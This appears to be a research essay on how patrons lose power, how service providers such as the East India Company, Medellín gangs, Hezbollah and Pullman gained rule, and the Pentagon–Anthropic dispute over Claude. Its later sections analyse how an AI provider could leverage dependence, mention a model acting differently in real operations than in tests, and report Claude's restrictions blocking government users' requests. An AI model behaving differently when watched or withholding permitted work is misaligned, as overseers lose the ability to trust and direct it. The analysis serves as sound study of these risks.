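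A large electorate probably doesn't end patronage by itself. The United States had more voters than Britain throughout this period, and its biggest machines were in its biggest cities. Poverty fits the timing better. Poor immigrants quickly gained the vote, and income inequality rose until about 1890. The machines faded after the Second World War, when wages rose and people could get unemployment pay and pensions from the government. Stokes and colleagues accept that a comparison of two countries can't settle the question, since Britain also had a central parliament that could change the rules everywhere at once.

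A more recent study of labour inspection also supports the idea that clients leave when they become more secure. Peveri and Pardelli (2025) compared municipalities before and after a labour office opened nearby. Stronger enforcement of labour law reduced the vote share of clientelist parties and local reports of vote buying. Workers with legal protection may need fewer favours. But clientelist parties also ran fewer candidates for mayor, so voters' independence explains only part of the decline.

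AI could reverse one of these changes. British politicians gave up on agents partly because dealing with voters one at a time cost so much, and software can do that cheaply for millions of people. Stokes and colleagues ask whether American parties' voter databases have already brought back a modern form of clientelism. The important difference, they note, is that the parties can no longer cut an individual voter off from government benefits. An AI provider could have both a voter database and the power to cut individuals off, because it controls its own service.

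### A party that ran short of favours

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. The political scientist Kenneth Greene argued in 2007 that it lasted so long because it could use the state's resources as its own. State-owned companies supplied it with jobs, contracts and campaign money that no rival could match. After a debt crisis in 1982, the government sold or closed most of these companies. Opposition parties became competitive, and the PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency three years later.

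Beatriz Magaloni, writing a year before Greene, put more weight on voters' reliance on government money. A town that elected the opposition risked losing that money, which kept many people voting for a party they disliked. Richer towns relied on it less and tended to stop supporting the PRI earlier. Repeated economic crises then weakened loyalty to the party in other towns.

In terms of Stokes's game, Greene's account is mainly about a shrinking benefit, while Magaloni's also involves a better exit option. It is hard to tell from Mexico which mattered more, because the country had only one transition to study and electoral reforms in the 1990s also ended the government's control over running elections. The Brazilian audits in the previous section are better controlled evidence that patrons with less to give lose clients, though the audits covered few places.

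Patrons who lose their supply of favours may turn to services they can't withhold as easily. Garay and Maroto found that mayors who were not allied with their governor expanded local health services, even if they had a strong record of clientelism. The mayors paid for this with money that arrived automatically under revenue-sharing rules.

An AI provider with growing revenue doesn't have the PRI's problem of shrinking resources. One that lost money on every user might have to withdraw cheap access, and could lose influence as a result. A shortage of computing capacity would have a mixed effect, because the provider would have less to give but customers would want it more.

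### Jobs by examination

A patron can lose the power to choose who gets jobs even when there are plenty to fill. Civil service laws took this power from American parties by requiring applicants for government jobs to compete in examinations. The federal government passed its law in 1883, but most states waited until after 1950. Illinois and Wisconsin passed general laws in 1905, and Mississippi and Montana only in 1976.

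*Patronage and Elections in U.S. States* (Folke, Hirano and Snyder, 2010) used these different dates to estimate how much patronage had helped parties win elections. It looked at parties that had only just won control of a state legislature between 1885 and 1995. Those that could still give out jobs were about 25 percentage points more likely to keep control through the next four elections. They also won more statewide offices, such as governor and attorney general. Favourable district boundaries can't explain those extra statewide wins, because the whole state votes for these offices.

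Parties that had already governed for years gained the most from patronage. They won about three out of four close elections before reform and had no such advantage afterwards. They may have used jobs and favours mainly in the closest contests, though Folke and colleagues also raise the possibility of fraud.

In states that adopted the laws after 1960, the share of state employees covered by civil service rules rose from less than 20% to more than 60%. The main doubt is whether a party's weakness causes the reform instead of resulting from it, since a party that expects to lose has a reason to protect the people it has already appointed. Ting, Snyder and colleagues (2013), in *Elections and reform*, also treat reform as a product of repeated competition between parties. Folke and colleagues left out the six years before and after each law, which reduces this problem without removing it. They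 also checked elections well before the ones they studied and found no consistent advantage there.

Civil service reform took power from party organisations but may have helped individual politicians build their own. Golden, Nazrullaeva and Potts (2026), in *Effects on Legislative Reentry of the Introduction of Merit Civil Service Appointments*, followed individual legislators in 45 states. After reform, the share who returned for the next session rose by about five percentage points. Of those first elected shortly before reform, 12% served for ten years, compared with 17% of those first elected shortly after. Under patronage, parties had moved loyal members between the legislature and government jobs. Golden and colleagues suggest that reform ended this practice and attracted people who wanted a career in the legislature, although their data on candidates are limited.

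Clients can also benefit from such rules. *Civil Service Adoption in America* points out that earlier research on cities mostly ignored municipal employees, who were arguably the main beneficiaries. An employee who owes her job to the mayor may welcome a law that lets her keep it without campaigning for him. Hospitals and ministries that rely on an AI company could likewise welcome a rule guaranteeing them service on equal terms, even if they had no complaint about the company.

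### Rules that leave room for leniency

Cash programmes like Mexico's Progresa apply the same idea to welfare, but someone still has to enforce their conditions. Brazil's Bolsa Família pays poor families a monthly stipend if their children attend school, and families that don't comply can have their payments delayed or stopped. Brollo (2017) studied the electoral effects of these penalties, using the chance variation in when families learned of them. Candidates from the president's coalition did worse in areas where more families found out just before the 2008 municipal elections rather than just after. An increase of one standard deviation in warnings lowered the vote share of the coalition's candidate for mayor by about one percentage point.

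Politicians therefore had a reason to go easy on families before a vote, and enforcement did weaken around elections in some towns whose mayors were the president's allies. Nobody asked the families for anything in return, so this wasn't clientelism, but it shows that public rules leave some discretion to whoever enforces them. An AI provider could publish the same terms for everyone and then overlook breaches by customers it liked while suspending others for the same offence.

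### Mayors who gave up favours

Some politicians stop using patronage even when no law forces them to. Weitz-Shapiro's *Curbing Clientelism in Argentina* describes three towns that help explain why.

Campo Santo was poor. Its welfare official, who handled requests for items such as medicine and mattresses, kept photographs of herself with the mayor on her desk, and said that people who got help voted for him even if they belonged to another party. Devoto was much richer, but its mayor still resisted a social worker who wanted to take people off the food list if they didn't need help. He had just started his fourth term, after an election in which the Peronists ran no candidate. Río Primero was about as prosperous as Devoto but had more competitive elections, and its mayor let the welfare office decide who got help.

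Weitz-Shapiro argues that favours win votes among the poor but lose them among better-off people, who dislike the practice. A mayor with no serious opponent can ignore their complaints. If most voters are poor, strong competition may even make him give out more favours. He has a reason to stop only if he faces both a large middle class and a real chance of losing, as Weitz-Shapiro writes in a summary included in The Monkey Cage's *Why Some Politicians Stop Buying Votes* (2013).

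Evidence from a sample of more than 125 municipalities fits this argument. *Curbing Clientelism in Argentina* reports that poorer and richer towns differed in their use of clientelism where competition was strong, but used it at similar rates where competition was weak. Because the study compares different towns at about the same time, something else about the competitive, prosperous ones could explain their behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the study had followed towns as they became richer or more competitive.

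The middle class may also object less than the theory requires. In a survey experiment in Argentina, Botero (2021) found that voters punished politicians less severely for clientelism than for enriching themselves. PoliSciData's *Clientelism Isn’t Only for the Poor* describes an experiment in Lebanon in which wealthier people responded to valuable offers from their own party.

The Lebanese result matters for AI. Middle-class Argentines have little use for a free mattress, so they lose nothing by disapproving of a mayor who hands out mattresses. Lawyers and engineers who needed a powerful AI system for their work would have much more to lose by objecting, and some might be clients themselves.

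### Why reforms come late or fail

Most of these reforms needed the consent of people who benefited from the old system. Supporters of the secret ballot proposed it in the House of Commons year after year from 1838, but it passed only in 1872. Many members would have preferred elections without bribery, but a member who stopped bribing alone risked losing his seat to someone who hadn't. The prime minister, William Gladstone, never liked the secret ballot much, but he promised to pass it because he needed the Radicals' support.

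Chile's reform came from Carlos Ibáñez, a president with fewer ties to the old system. He had won in 1952 by campaigning against the traditional parties, and some of his allies hoped to win rural votes. Baland and Robinson think he probably introduced the secret ballot to break the landowners' hold on the countryside, though they say researchers have hardly studied his motives.

A law can also fail to cover the people who control the money. New York's campaign finance act of 1890 applied to candidates but not to party committees, which ran most campaigns. Similarly, the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began federal civil service reform, left out more than half of the roughly 200,000 federal jobs.

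Patrons who lose one benefit often find another. During the Depression, the federal government created a huge public works programme that doubled the number of public jobs in cities like New York and Chicago. Its director tried to keep party politics out of it, but the party machines soon gained influence over who got the jobs. Chicago's precinct captains also helped people apply for the new federal pensions and welfare payments, and applicants might feel they owed the captain for a pension they were entitled to anyway. By 1936, two-thirds of the captains said they acted as employment or welfare brokers, up from one-third in 1928.

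Progresa, a rule-based programme in Mexico, paid its recipients through bank cards. In 2011 a PRI candidate for governor of the State of Mexico imitated its cards by giving out more than two million of his own. He promised that holders could use them for benefits such as scholarships, pensions and food support. The cards would be worth something only if he won, so they gave voters the same reason to support him as a patronage job would.

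An AI provider might adapt in similar ways. If a law required it to charge equal prices, it could offer its friends earlier access to new models or more help from its engineers. Such a law should be easier to pass than the British and American reforms, because legislators would be restricting a company, whereas the British and American legislators had to restrict methods that had helped to elect them. That advantage could disappear once the government relies on the company, or the company starts helping legislators to win elections.

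### How strong the evidence is for each cause

The table lists the causes from best to least supported. It includes the water-tank trial as evidence about exit options and the audits as evidence about resources.

| Cause of decline | What it affects | Evidence | Would an AI provider be exposed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients get help elsewhere | Exit | Strong: a randomised trial, supported by British and American history | Yes, if customers can really replace the service |
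| Fixed rules replace favours | Discretion | Fairly strong: US states reformed at different dates | Yes, if someone checks who gets what |
| Patrons can't see compliance | Monitoring | Strong in Chile, weaker in Britain and the United States | Partly: private users can hide what they do, but governments mostly can't |
| Competition combines with a middle class that objects | Discretion, which the patron gives up by choice | Moderate: a comparison of Argentine towns | Doubtful, since the middle class may need the service |
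| The patron runs short of benefits | Resources | Moderate: Mexico's transition and a small study of audits | Not while its revenue and computing capacity are growing |
| The electorate becomes larger | Monitoring, which costs more | Weak: American machines thrived in big cities | No, because software can watch many people cheaply |

Exit ranks first because researchers assigned the tanks at random, but that trial measured a loss of votes and didn't bring down a patronage system. The civil service study ranks above the Chilean one because it covers many separate reforms, while Chile had only one. It also ranks above the American case, where the machines survived reform.

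Timing matters as much as the order. In Britain, 45 years passed between the first yearly proposal for a secret ballot and the law that made bribery rare, and American political machines lasted for decades after their states adopted the secret ballot. Rules that help customers change AI suppliers address the best-supported cause in the table, but they can't help a customer who has no other supplier.

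## Service providers outside the state that came to rule

Most of the patrons described so far held public office or worked for a party that wanted it. An AI company would start outside government, as a supplier. Other outsiders have gone from supplying a service to ruling people, including a trading company in Bengal, drug gangs in Colombia, a religious movement in Lebanon and an American manufacturer that owned its workers' houses. They also had soldiers, land or a loyal following, so their histories help test whether providing a service is ever enough by itself to gain power.

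### An army for hire in Bengal

The English East India Company went to Bengal to trade, and from 1717 it could export goods from there duty-free. It also kept forts there, which alarmed the Nawab, Bengal's ruler. In June 1756 he captured its base at Calcutta. The Company retook the town with troops from Madras, plotted with the Nawab's discontented ministers, and defeated him at Plassey in 1757. It then put his paymaster, Mir Jafar, on the throne.

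From then on, the Company supplied Bengal with military protection. *The Making of British India* (Muir, 1915) collects letters and treaties that show how payment for this service turned into control. Mir Jafar faced invasions by the Mughal emperor's son and by the Marathas, another Indian power. He needed the Company's troops to hold Bengal but couldn't pay for them. According to one Company official, Mir Jafar's court secretly asked the Dutch for soldiers instead. The Company defeated the Dutch force that arrived in 1759.

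In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim. Under a new treaty, the Company's army would support him, and the Company would keep the revenue of three districts to cover the cost. This gave the Company part of Mir Kasim's tax base, so he could not simply stop paying, as he could have with cash payments.

Mir Kasim then tried to become less dependent on the Company. He cut his court's spending, paid off his debt to it and trained his own army. He also clashed with the Company's employees, who were using its duty-free passes for their private trade inside Bengal. When he abolished the duties for everyone, so that local merchants could compete, most of the Company's council in Calcutta insisted that he tax the locals again. War broke out in 1763, and the Company's governor, Henry Vansittart, later admitted that the English had attacked first. The Company drove Mir Kasim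 out, and in 1764 it defeated an alliance that included the emperor.

Robert Clive, who returned to run the Company's affairs in Bengal in 1765, thought Vansittart had been wrong to advise Mir Kasim to save money and build a good army. Clive wanted to convince the next Nawab that the Company's troops were "his best, his only support against foreign enemies". That September the new Nawab, still a boy, accepted a fixed allowance of about £530,000 a year. The agreement capped what he could spend on soldiers and guards, so he could not repeat Mir Kasim's attempt to build an army. Like the landlords in Maharashtra, the Company protected its position by weakening the Nawab's alternatives to it.

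A month earlier, the emperor had granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company would pay him £260,000 a year and keep what remained after the Nawab's allowance. Clive put the total revenue at £3 million, which would have left about £2.2 million for troops, other costs and profit. The grant gave legal form to a position that the Company had won by fighting. The emperor gave up little, because he had no control over the three provinces at the time, as *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out.

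At this point the Company went from serving the Nawab to ruling Bengal. It had once sent him bills, and now it paid him an allowance. It was much slower to accept the duties of a ruler, and left tax collection to Indian deputies until 1772. In 1770 a famine reportedly killed a third of Bengal's people, and Muir thinks harsh tax collection added to the suffering.

The Company also sold protection to Oudh, Bengal's neighbour. In their treaty of August 1765, reproduced in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, the Company promised military help that Oudh would pay for and gained the right to trade there duty-free.

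Muir celebrates British rule in his commentary, and most of his documents come from British officials defending their own conduct. These officials are more convincing where they admit something embarrassing, as Vansittart did about the war.

### Gangs that settle quarrels

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a well-funded government and a fairly professional police force, yet nearly every low- or middle-income neighbourhood has a gang. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Gang rule*, counted about 350 of them and interviewed 140 members of gangs and larger criminal organisations. The gangs make most of their money from drugs, but many also stop street fights, punish thieves, collect debts and settle disputes between neighbours. In return, some residents and businesses pay a weekly fee that locals call a *vacuna* (vaccine), typically $1 for a household and $2 for a business.

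Residents can call the police or go to a municipal office instead. But in a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, people in 31% of these neighbourhoods reported that the gang responded to trouble more often than the state did. Gang members live nearby and are available on holidays. They are also armed, and about half of those surveyed said that anyone who refused to pay would face threats or assault, while others expected only to lose the gang's protection. Even so, just 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the gang.

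Many scholars think gangs govern where the state is weak, so more policing and better public services should push them out. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a 1987 reform that redrew the city's districts. The reform left some street blocks closer to their police station and municipal offices than similar blocks just across a new boundary. Over the next thirty years, the city more than doubled its police officers per resident, so the closer blocks were nearer to a state whose presence was growing.

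Being 400 metres closer to the state raised the gangs' governing activity on a block by about 24%. The state's response to disputes and disorder rose by about 11%, but that increase could be due to chance.

Gang leaders told the researchers that they might govern more when the police are close because trouble on the street brings police, who scare off customers and seize drugs. Keeping order therefore protects the gang's main business. The survey fits this account, since gangs responded most strongly where they could expect large drug profits and hardly at all where they could expect little.

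The leaders also believed that residents they had helped would hide them from the police, but the researchers found no sign that governing made residents more loyal. Near the most profitable drug markets, being closer to the state lowered people's opinion of both the gang and the government, even though the gang was doing more for them. Opinion of the gang might have fallen further if it had done nothing. The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded which blocks had gangs before 1987, so the researchers have to assume that the city didn't draw the new boundaries around gang territory.

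Most Medellín neighbourhoods had a gang in the 1980s and 1990s, when members wanted companionship and protection from other armed groups. The gangs seem to have started governing only in the 2000s, when local drug sales became profitable. Blattman and colleagues contrast them with gangs in El Salvador, which had almost no retail drug trade to protect. Those gangs extorted money from residents and gave them little or no order in return, so an armed group can control a neighbourhood without providing much of a service.

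An AI company might also offer a public service to protect a more profitable business. For example, it could give a government free fraud detection, or it could police misuse of its own products so thoroughly that regulators saw little reason to step in. If it behaved like the gangs, it would do this most where regulators were closest and it had the most to lose. Users might not become more loyal, but the company could still gain if officials left it alone.

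### Clinics and a militia in Lebanon

Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party and social movement with its own militia, and most of its supporters are Shia Muslims. It runs clinics and schools and helps poor families. Flanigan and Abdel-Samad report that it helped people trapped in their homes by a 1992 snowstorm in the Bekaa valley, and that Shia Lebanese quickly came to see it as a movement for the poor.

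The Lebanese state provides little welfare. Hezbollah offers some, but so do religious charities, secular organisations and nearly all the country's other political parties. The political scientist Melani Cammett explains in Good Authority's *How Hezbollah helps (and what it gets out of it)* (2014) that Hezbollah changed whom it helped as its aims changed. In its early years it worked mostly outside formal politics and gave the most to its committed supporters. From the mid-2000s it sought more seats in parliament and government, which required votes from other people, so it began to help them too, though less than it helped its committed supporters. After a war in 2006, for instance, it gave assistance to Christian families. When it later sent fighters to Syria, reports suggested that it was again favouring its core supporters, especially the fighters' families.

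A comparison with another party supports this explanation. Duarte, summarising a study by Cammett and Sukriti Issar, reports that the Future Movement, which drew mainly on Sunni Muslims and relied heavily on elections, did more to reach people outside its own sect. An AI provider that wanted votes would probably also spread its benefits widely, while one that wanted a small group to take risks for it would have reason to concentrate them on that group.

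It is hard to tell how much support the welfare brought Hezbollah. In a 2001 poll, more than half of Lebanese voters named a candidate's social services as one of their two main reasons for choosing him. Between the elections of 2005 and 2009, Hezbollah's share of the Christian vote rose in every district where it had candidates. But it had allied with a largely Christian party in 2006, and many of that party's supporters probably voted for Hezbollah because of the alliance. Hezbollah's share of the Sunni vote fell. Cammett acknowledges that she has studied the people who receive welfare much less systematically than the organisations that provide it.

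In her account, a party's clinics can win it support without turning away patients who vote for someone else. Some people feel obliged to support the party that helped them or their relatives, but she also emphasises belonging and reputation. A permanent clinic is a sign to the neighbourhood that the organisation intends to stay. Even people who have never used it may conclude that an organisation that runs a clinic well could run a government. An AI company could gain this kind of reputation without threatening anyone, but its supporters would then follow it out of admiration rather than dependence.

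Hezbollah's shift from providing services to ruling in Lebanon has no single date. The group kept an armed force outside the state's control while it moved further into elections and government. Its welfare work helped it keep and widen its following, but the separate effect of that work can't be measured, because there is no otherwise identical movement without a militia to compare it with.

### A landlord near Chicago

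George Pullman's company, which made railway sleeping cars, built a town near Chicago for its workers. A Macmillan history textbook describes 1,800 homes, with parks, a library and shops but no saloon. The housing was better than in neighbouring areas, and rents were 10% to 20% higher. Pullman refused to sell any of the land, so he could evict anyone he considered a troublemaker, and as their employer he could also fire them.

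A worker who disliked the rent could find cheaper housing nearby, but finding another job was harder, especially in the depression that began in 1893. According to the Pullman Museum's *Labor and Race Relations*, the company cut its workforce from 5,500 to 3,300 and wages by an average of 25%. It did not lower rents. After a 25% cut, a worker who had been spending a quarter of his wage on rent would have spent a third. An official report excerpted in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* records that the company treated wages and rents as separate matters and said there was nothing to arbitrate.

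Pullman's workers went on strike on 11 May 1894. The American Railway Union then organised a boycott of trains with Pullman cars, according to Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*. *The Pullman Strike and Boycott (June, 1894)* reports that about 50,000 workers joined and that rail traffic almost stopped in much of the country. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott and sent troops, and the strike failed.

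The company had won with the government's help, but it soon lost the town. Illinois had sued to take away its charter, the legal document that allowed it to operate. In October 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois, in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, overturned a judgment that had favoured the company, with three judges dissenting. The company then had to sell the houses.

Pullman had more power over his tenants than an ordinary landlord because he owned the whole town and employed its residents, so a worker who defied him risked losing both home and job. But this also meant that his wage cuts harmed thousands of people at once, and they already knew each other. An AI provider that made the same demand of all its customers on the same day might similarly unite them. It would face less resistance if it approached them one at a time, particularly if they didn't know what it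 had asked of the others.

### Who gets the credit

Aid agencies and charities supply food, vaccines and schooling in many countries, often to people who have no other source. Very few of these organisations have gone on to govern anyone, which suggests that people's dependence on a provider is not enough to give it political power.

Their work doesn't necessarily weaken people's attachment to the state either. The political scientist Jennifer Brass found that in Kenya, services from non-governmental organisations tended, if anything, to improve people's opinion of the government. Simone Dietrich and Matthew Winters, who study foreign aid, found that people who learn that a foreign donor paid for a service don't necessarily lose confidence in their own government, and may gain some. People may credit officials with attracting the help or managing it well.

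People often credit a service to whoever is most visible in delivering it. Chicago's precinct captains earned gratitude for federal pensions by helping people apply for them. Hezbollah's clinics are permanent buildings in the neighbourhoods they serve, so residents can easily tell who runs them.

A provider that people can see will also get the blame if the service is poor. In a separate two-year experiment, Blattman and colleagues studied what happened when Medellín's government sent more civilian staff into dozens of small neighbourhoods. On average, people's opinion of the government didn't change. It improved where the government had already worked well, but fell where the government had been weak and failed to meet their expectations.

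AI often reaches the public under a name other than its developer's. If a pension office answers questions with a chatbot built on a company's model, pensioners will probably thank or blame the office. Most may never learn the company's name, so the company would gain no following, but the office might still be unable to manage without it. An AI provider that wanted a popular movement would need people to know what it did for them, while one that wanted a concession from the pension minister would only need the minister to know how much the office relied on it.

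The aid studies measure what citizens think of their government, but provide little evidence of what a donor can get from a government that needs its money. Foreign lenders and donors have often demanded policy changes in return for funds, even though most of the citizens who benefited would never have voted for them. Still, a government that agrees to such terms remains in office and can break its promises once the money arrives.

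### Whether service was ever enough

None of the four providers came to rule through a service alone. The East India Company defeated one Nawab before it began protecting the next, and later gained the right to collect taxes. Hezbollah had a militia and a religious following. Medellín's gangs already had armed members when they began settling disputes. Pullman had no army, but he owned the land, and the government supplied the force that broke the strike.

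Of the four cases, Pullman came closest to holding power without force of his own, and his power was the narrowest and the easiest to remove. It depended on property rights that the courts enforced until 1898, a year after his death, when they ruled against his company. An AI company's control over its data centres, contracts and software depends on courts in much the same way. A government that still commands its police and judges can take that control away, as long as the company is within its reach and it can bear the disruption.

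Bengal is harder to classify because the service the East India Company provided was military force. The Nawab couldn't use a hired army against the company that owned it, and when one Nawab, Mir Kasim, built his own army, he lost to the Company. The closest AI equivalent would be a company that ran a country's weapons systems and could switch them off from abroad. The country's government would have lost much of its ability to use force against its supplier. A company that only ran a tax office's software would be far weaker than the East India Company, because it would process the money without any right to keep it or set the tax rates.

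Providers may not need force to gain influence short of outright rule. The East India Company got its exemption from export duties forty years before Plassey, when it had not yet conquered Bengal, although it already had armed ships and some fortified posts, so its influence wasn't purely commercial. The evidence that service alone was never enough is therefore much stronger for taking over a government than for gaining influence over one. An AI company would more plausibly seek a tax exemption or a favourable law than the right to govern a province.

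### The providers that history forgets

These four cases are well known because the providers gained so much power. Providers that supplied something just as important but never ruled attract less attention. The French and Dutch also had trading companies in Bengal, for example, but neither came to collect its taxes. Many other employers have housed their workers without becoming as notorious as Pullman.

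A historian who studied only the providers that came to rule could mistake a common condition for the cause of their success. If 1,000 organisations supplied a vital service and five came to rule, all five might have had customers with no good alternative, but so might most of the other 995. The French and Dutch companies are useful comparisons because they traded profitably with Bengal but didn't come to rule it, which shows that such trade didn't lead to rule by itself.

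The Medellín study largely avoids this problem because it surveyed all of the city's low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, including those where the gang had chosen not to govern. Nobody has done a comparable survey of companies and charities that provide vital services.

Successes can also go unrecorded. A company that used its service to block a law would leave fewer traces than the East India Company did in conquering Bengal, especially if officials wanted to keep the deal secret. The small number of known cases is therefore better evidence that providers rarely take over governments than that they rarely influence them.

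## Governments that depend on a technology supplier

Governments already rely on a few private companies for satellite links, cloud storage and AI. It is usually hard to see how much power this gives the companies, because neither side has a reason to test it, but several public disputes since 2022 have tested it. In some, a company limited what an army could do with its service. In others, a foreign government was in a position to use the company against the customer. The best documented dispute is between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

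### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. That July the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI also won contracts. Of the four companies, only Anthropic had a model on the military's classified networks, partly because its tools had been the easiest to deploy, according to a defence official. The Pentagon didn't know how heavily it relied on Anthropic's tools and was reportedly asking its commands to find out.

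Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from the two sides' emails. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

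On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. But he said that he had many other vendors and that Anthropic would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would ban Claude by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, arguing that it was essential to national security.

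Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that already used them, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men still wanted the service to continue for the time being. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the transition. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in its war on Iran a week later.

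### Seven months to leave

Before the ban, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were behind in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). After the ban, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

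According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), the change had sent some staff back to searching data by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose AI agents they had built to sift large datasets. The software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence analysis and targeting system, because Claude's coding tool had produced many of the system's prompts and workflows. Some people were delaying the switch, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was counting on a settlement before the deadline. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American pointed out that each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so people who have learned to work around Claude's have to start again with another model.

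The move went faster than Saunders expected. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Palantir had finished its part months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Claude between seven and eight months after Hegseth's order, more than a month past his deadline (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*). The Pentagon had three well-funded American companies eager to take over and a president demanding that it leave Anthropic, neither of which a health ministry in a small country would have.

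People disagree about whether the replacements are as good. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Part of that gap is due to the Pentagon's platform, since the official also complained that it offered no way to build agents.

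The military's next change of supplier should be easier. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently integrated a Google model within four days of its commercial release. If that is typical, some of the work done in those seven months made switching permanently easier. Michael said relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals.

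A supplier that loses its hold over a customer can regain some of it by building something that nobody else has. The government had several suppliers but remained interested in Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and offered national security agencies free help with it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using it. The president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but Lin had suspended that order by then.

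### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

In a memorandum justifying the ban, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not, which the government didn't rebut. After delivering a model, Anthropic couldn't change it, shut it down or see what the military typed. It would have to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before using. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

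Anthropic therefore couldn't withdraw the service or tell whether the Pentagon was complying, which are two of the abilities that let a supplier turn a service into power. It could only refuse to supply later models, which would have hurt the Pentagon gradually as its old version fell behind.

The government also raised a narrower worry, harder to dismiss, that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a model before delivery. Even a company that can't withdraw a delivered model has already decided how that model will behave. Lin replied that the government had not explained in its record why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change. That reply depends on how good the tests are, and a model could behave differently in a real operation than in a test.

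The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had asked for a say in military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two limits. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy.

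A fixed rule against autonomous weapons gives a supplier no further influence once both sides have signed the contract. If officers have to ask for exceptions, they need the supplier's goodwill each time, and the supplier could start to want something in return. Offering exceptions would therefore have given Anthropic more power over the military than a flat refusal, though the offer may look like a compromise.

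### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk. Michael wrote of their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

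A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

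The appeals court was also more reluctant to second-guess the military during a war. In April it refused to suspend the ban, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too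 little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings before. The case was still open in November. Until the court decides, the military and its contractors can't use Claude in military work. The two courts' first rulings, in March and April, had split in the same way. After those rulings, MeriTalk reported that other agencies could still work with Anthropic and that defence contractors could use Claude for non-military work.

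### The supplier in the client's position

Anthropic asked for limits on the use of its own product, whereas a patron would have asked for votes, favourable laws or a say in who held office. But if the Pentagon had accepted those limits because it couldn't manage without Claude, its dependence would have let a private company set military policy. This matters even to people who approve of the limits, because another supplier could use the same kind of dependence to demand something they disliked.

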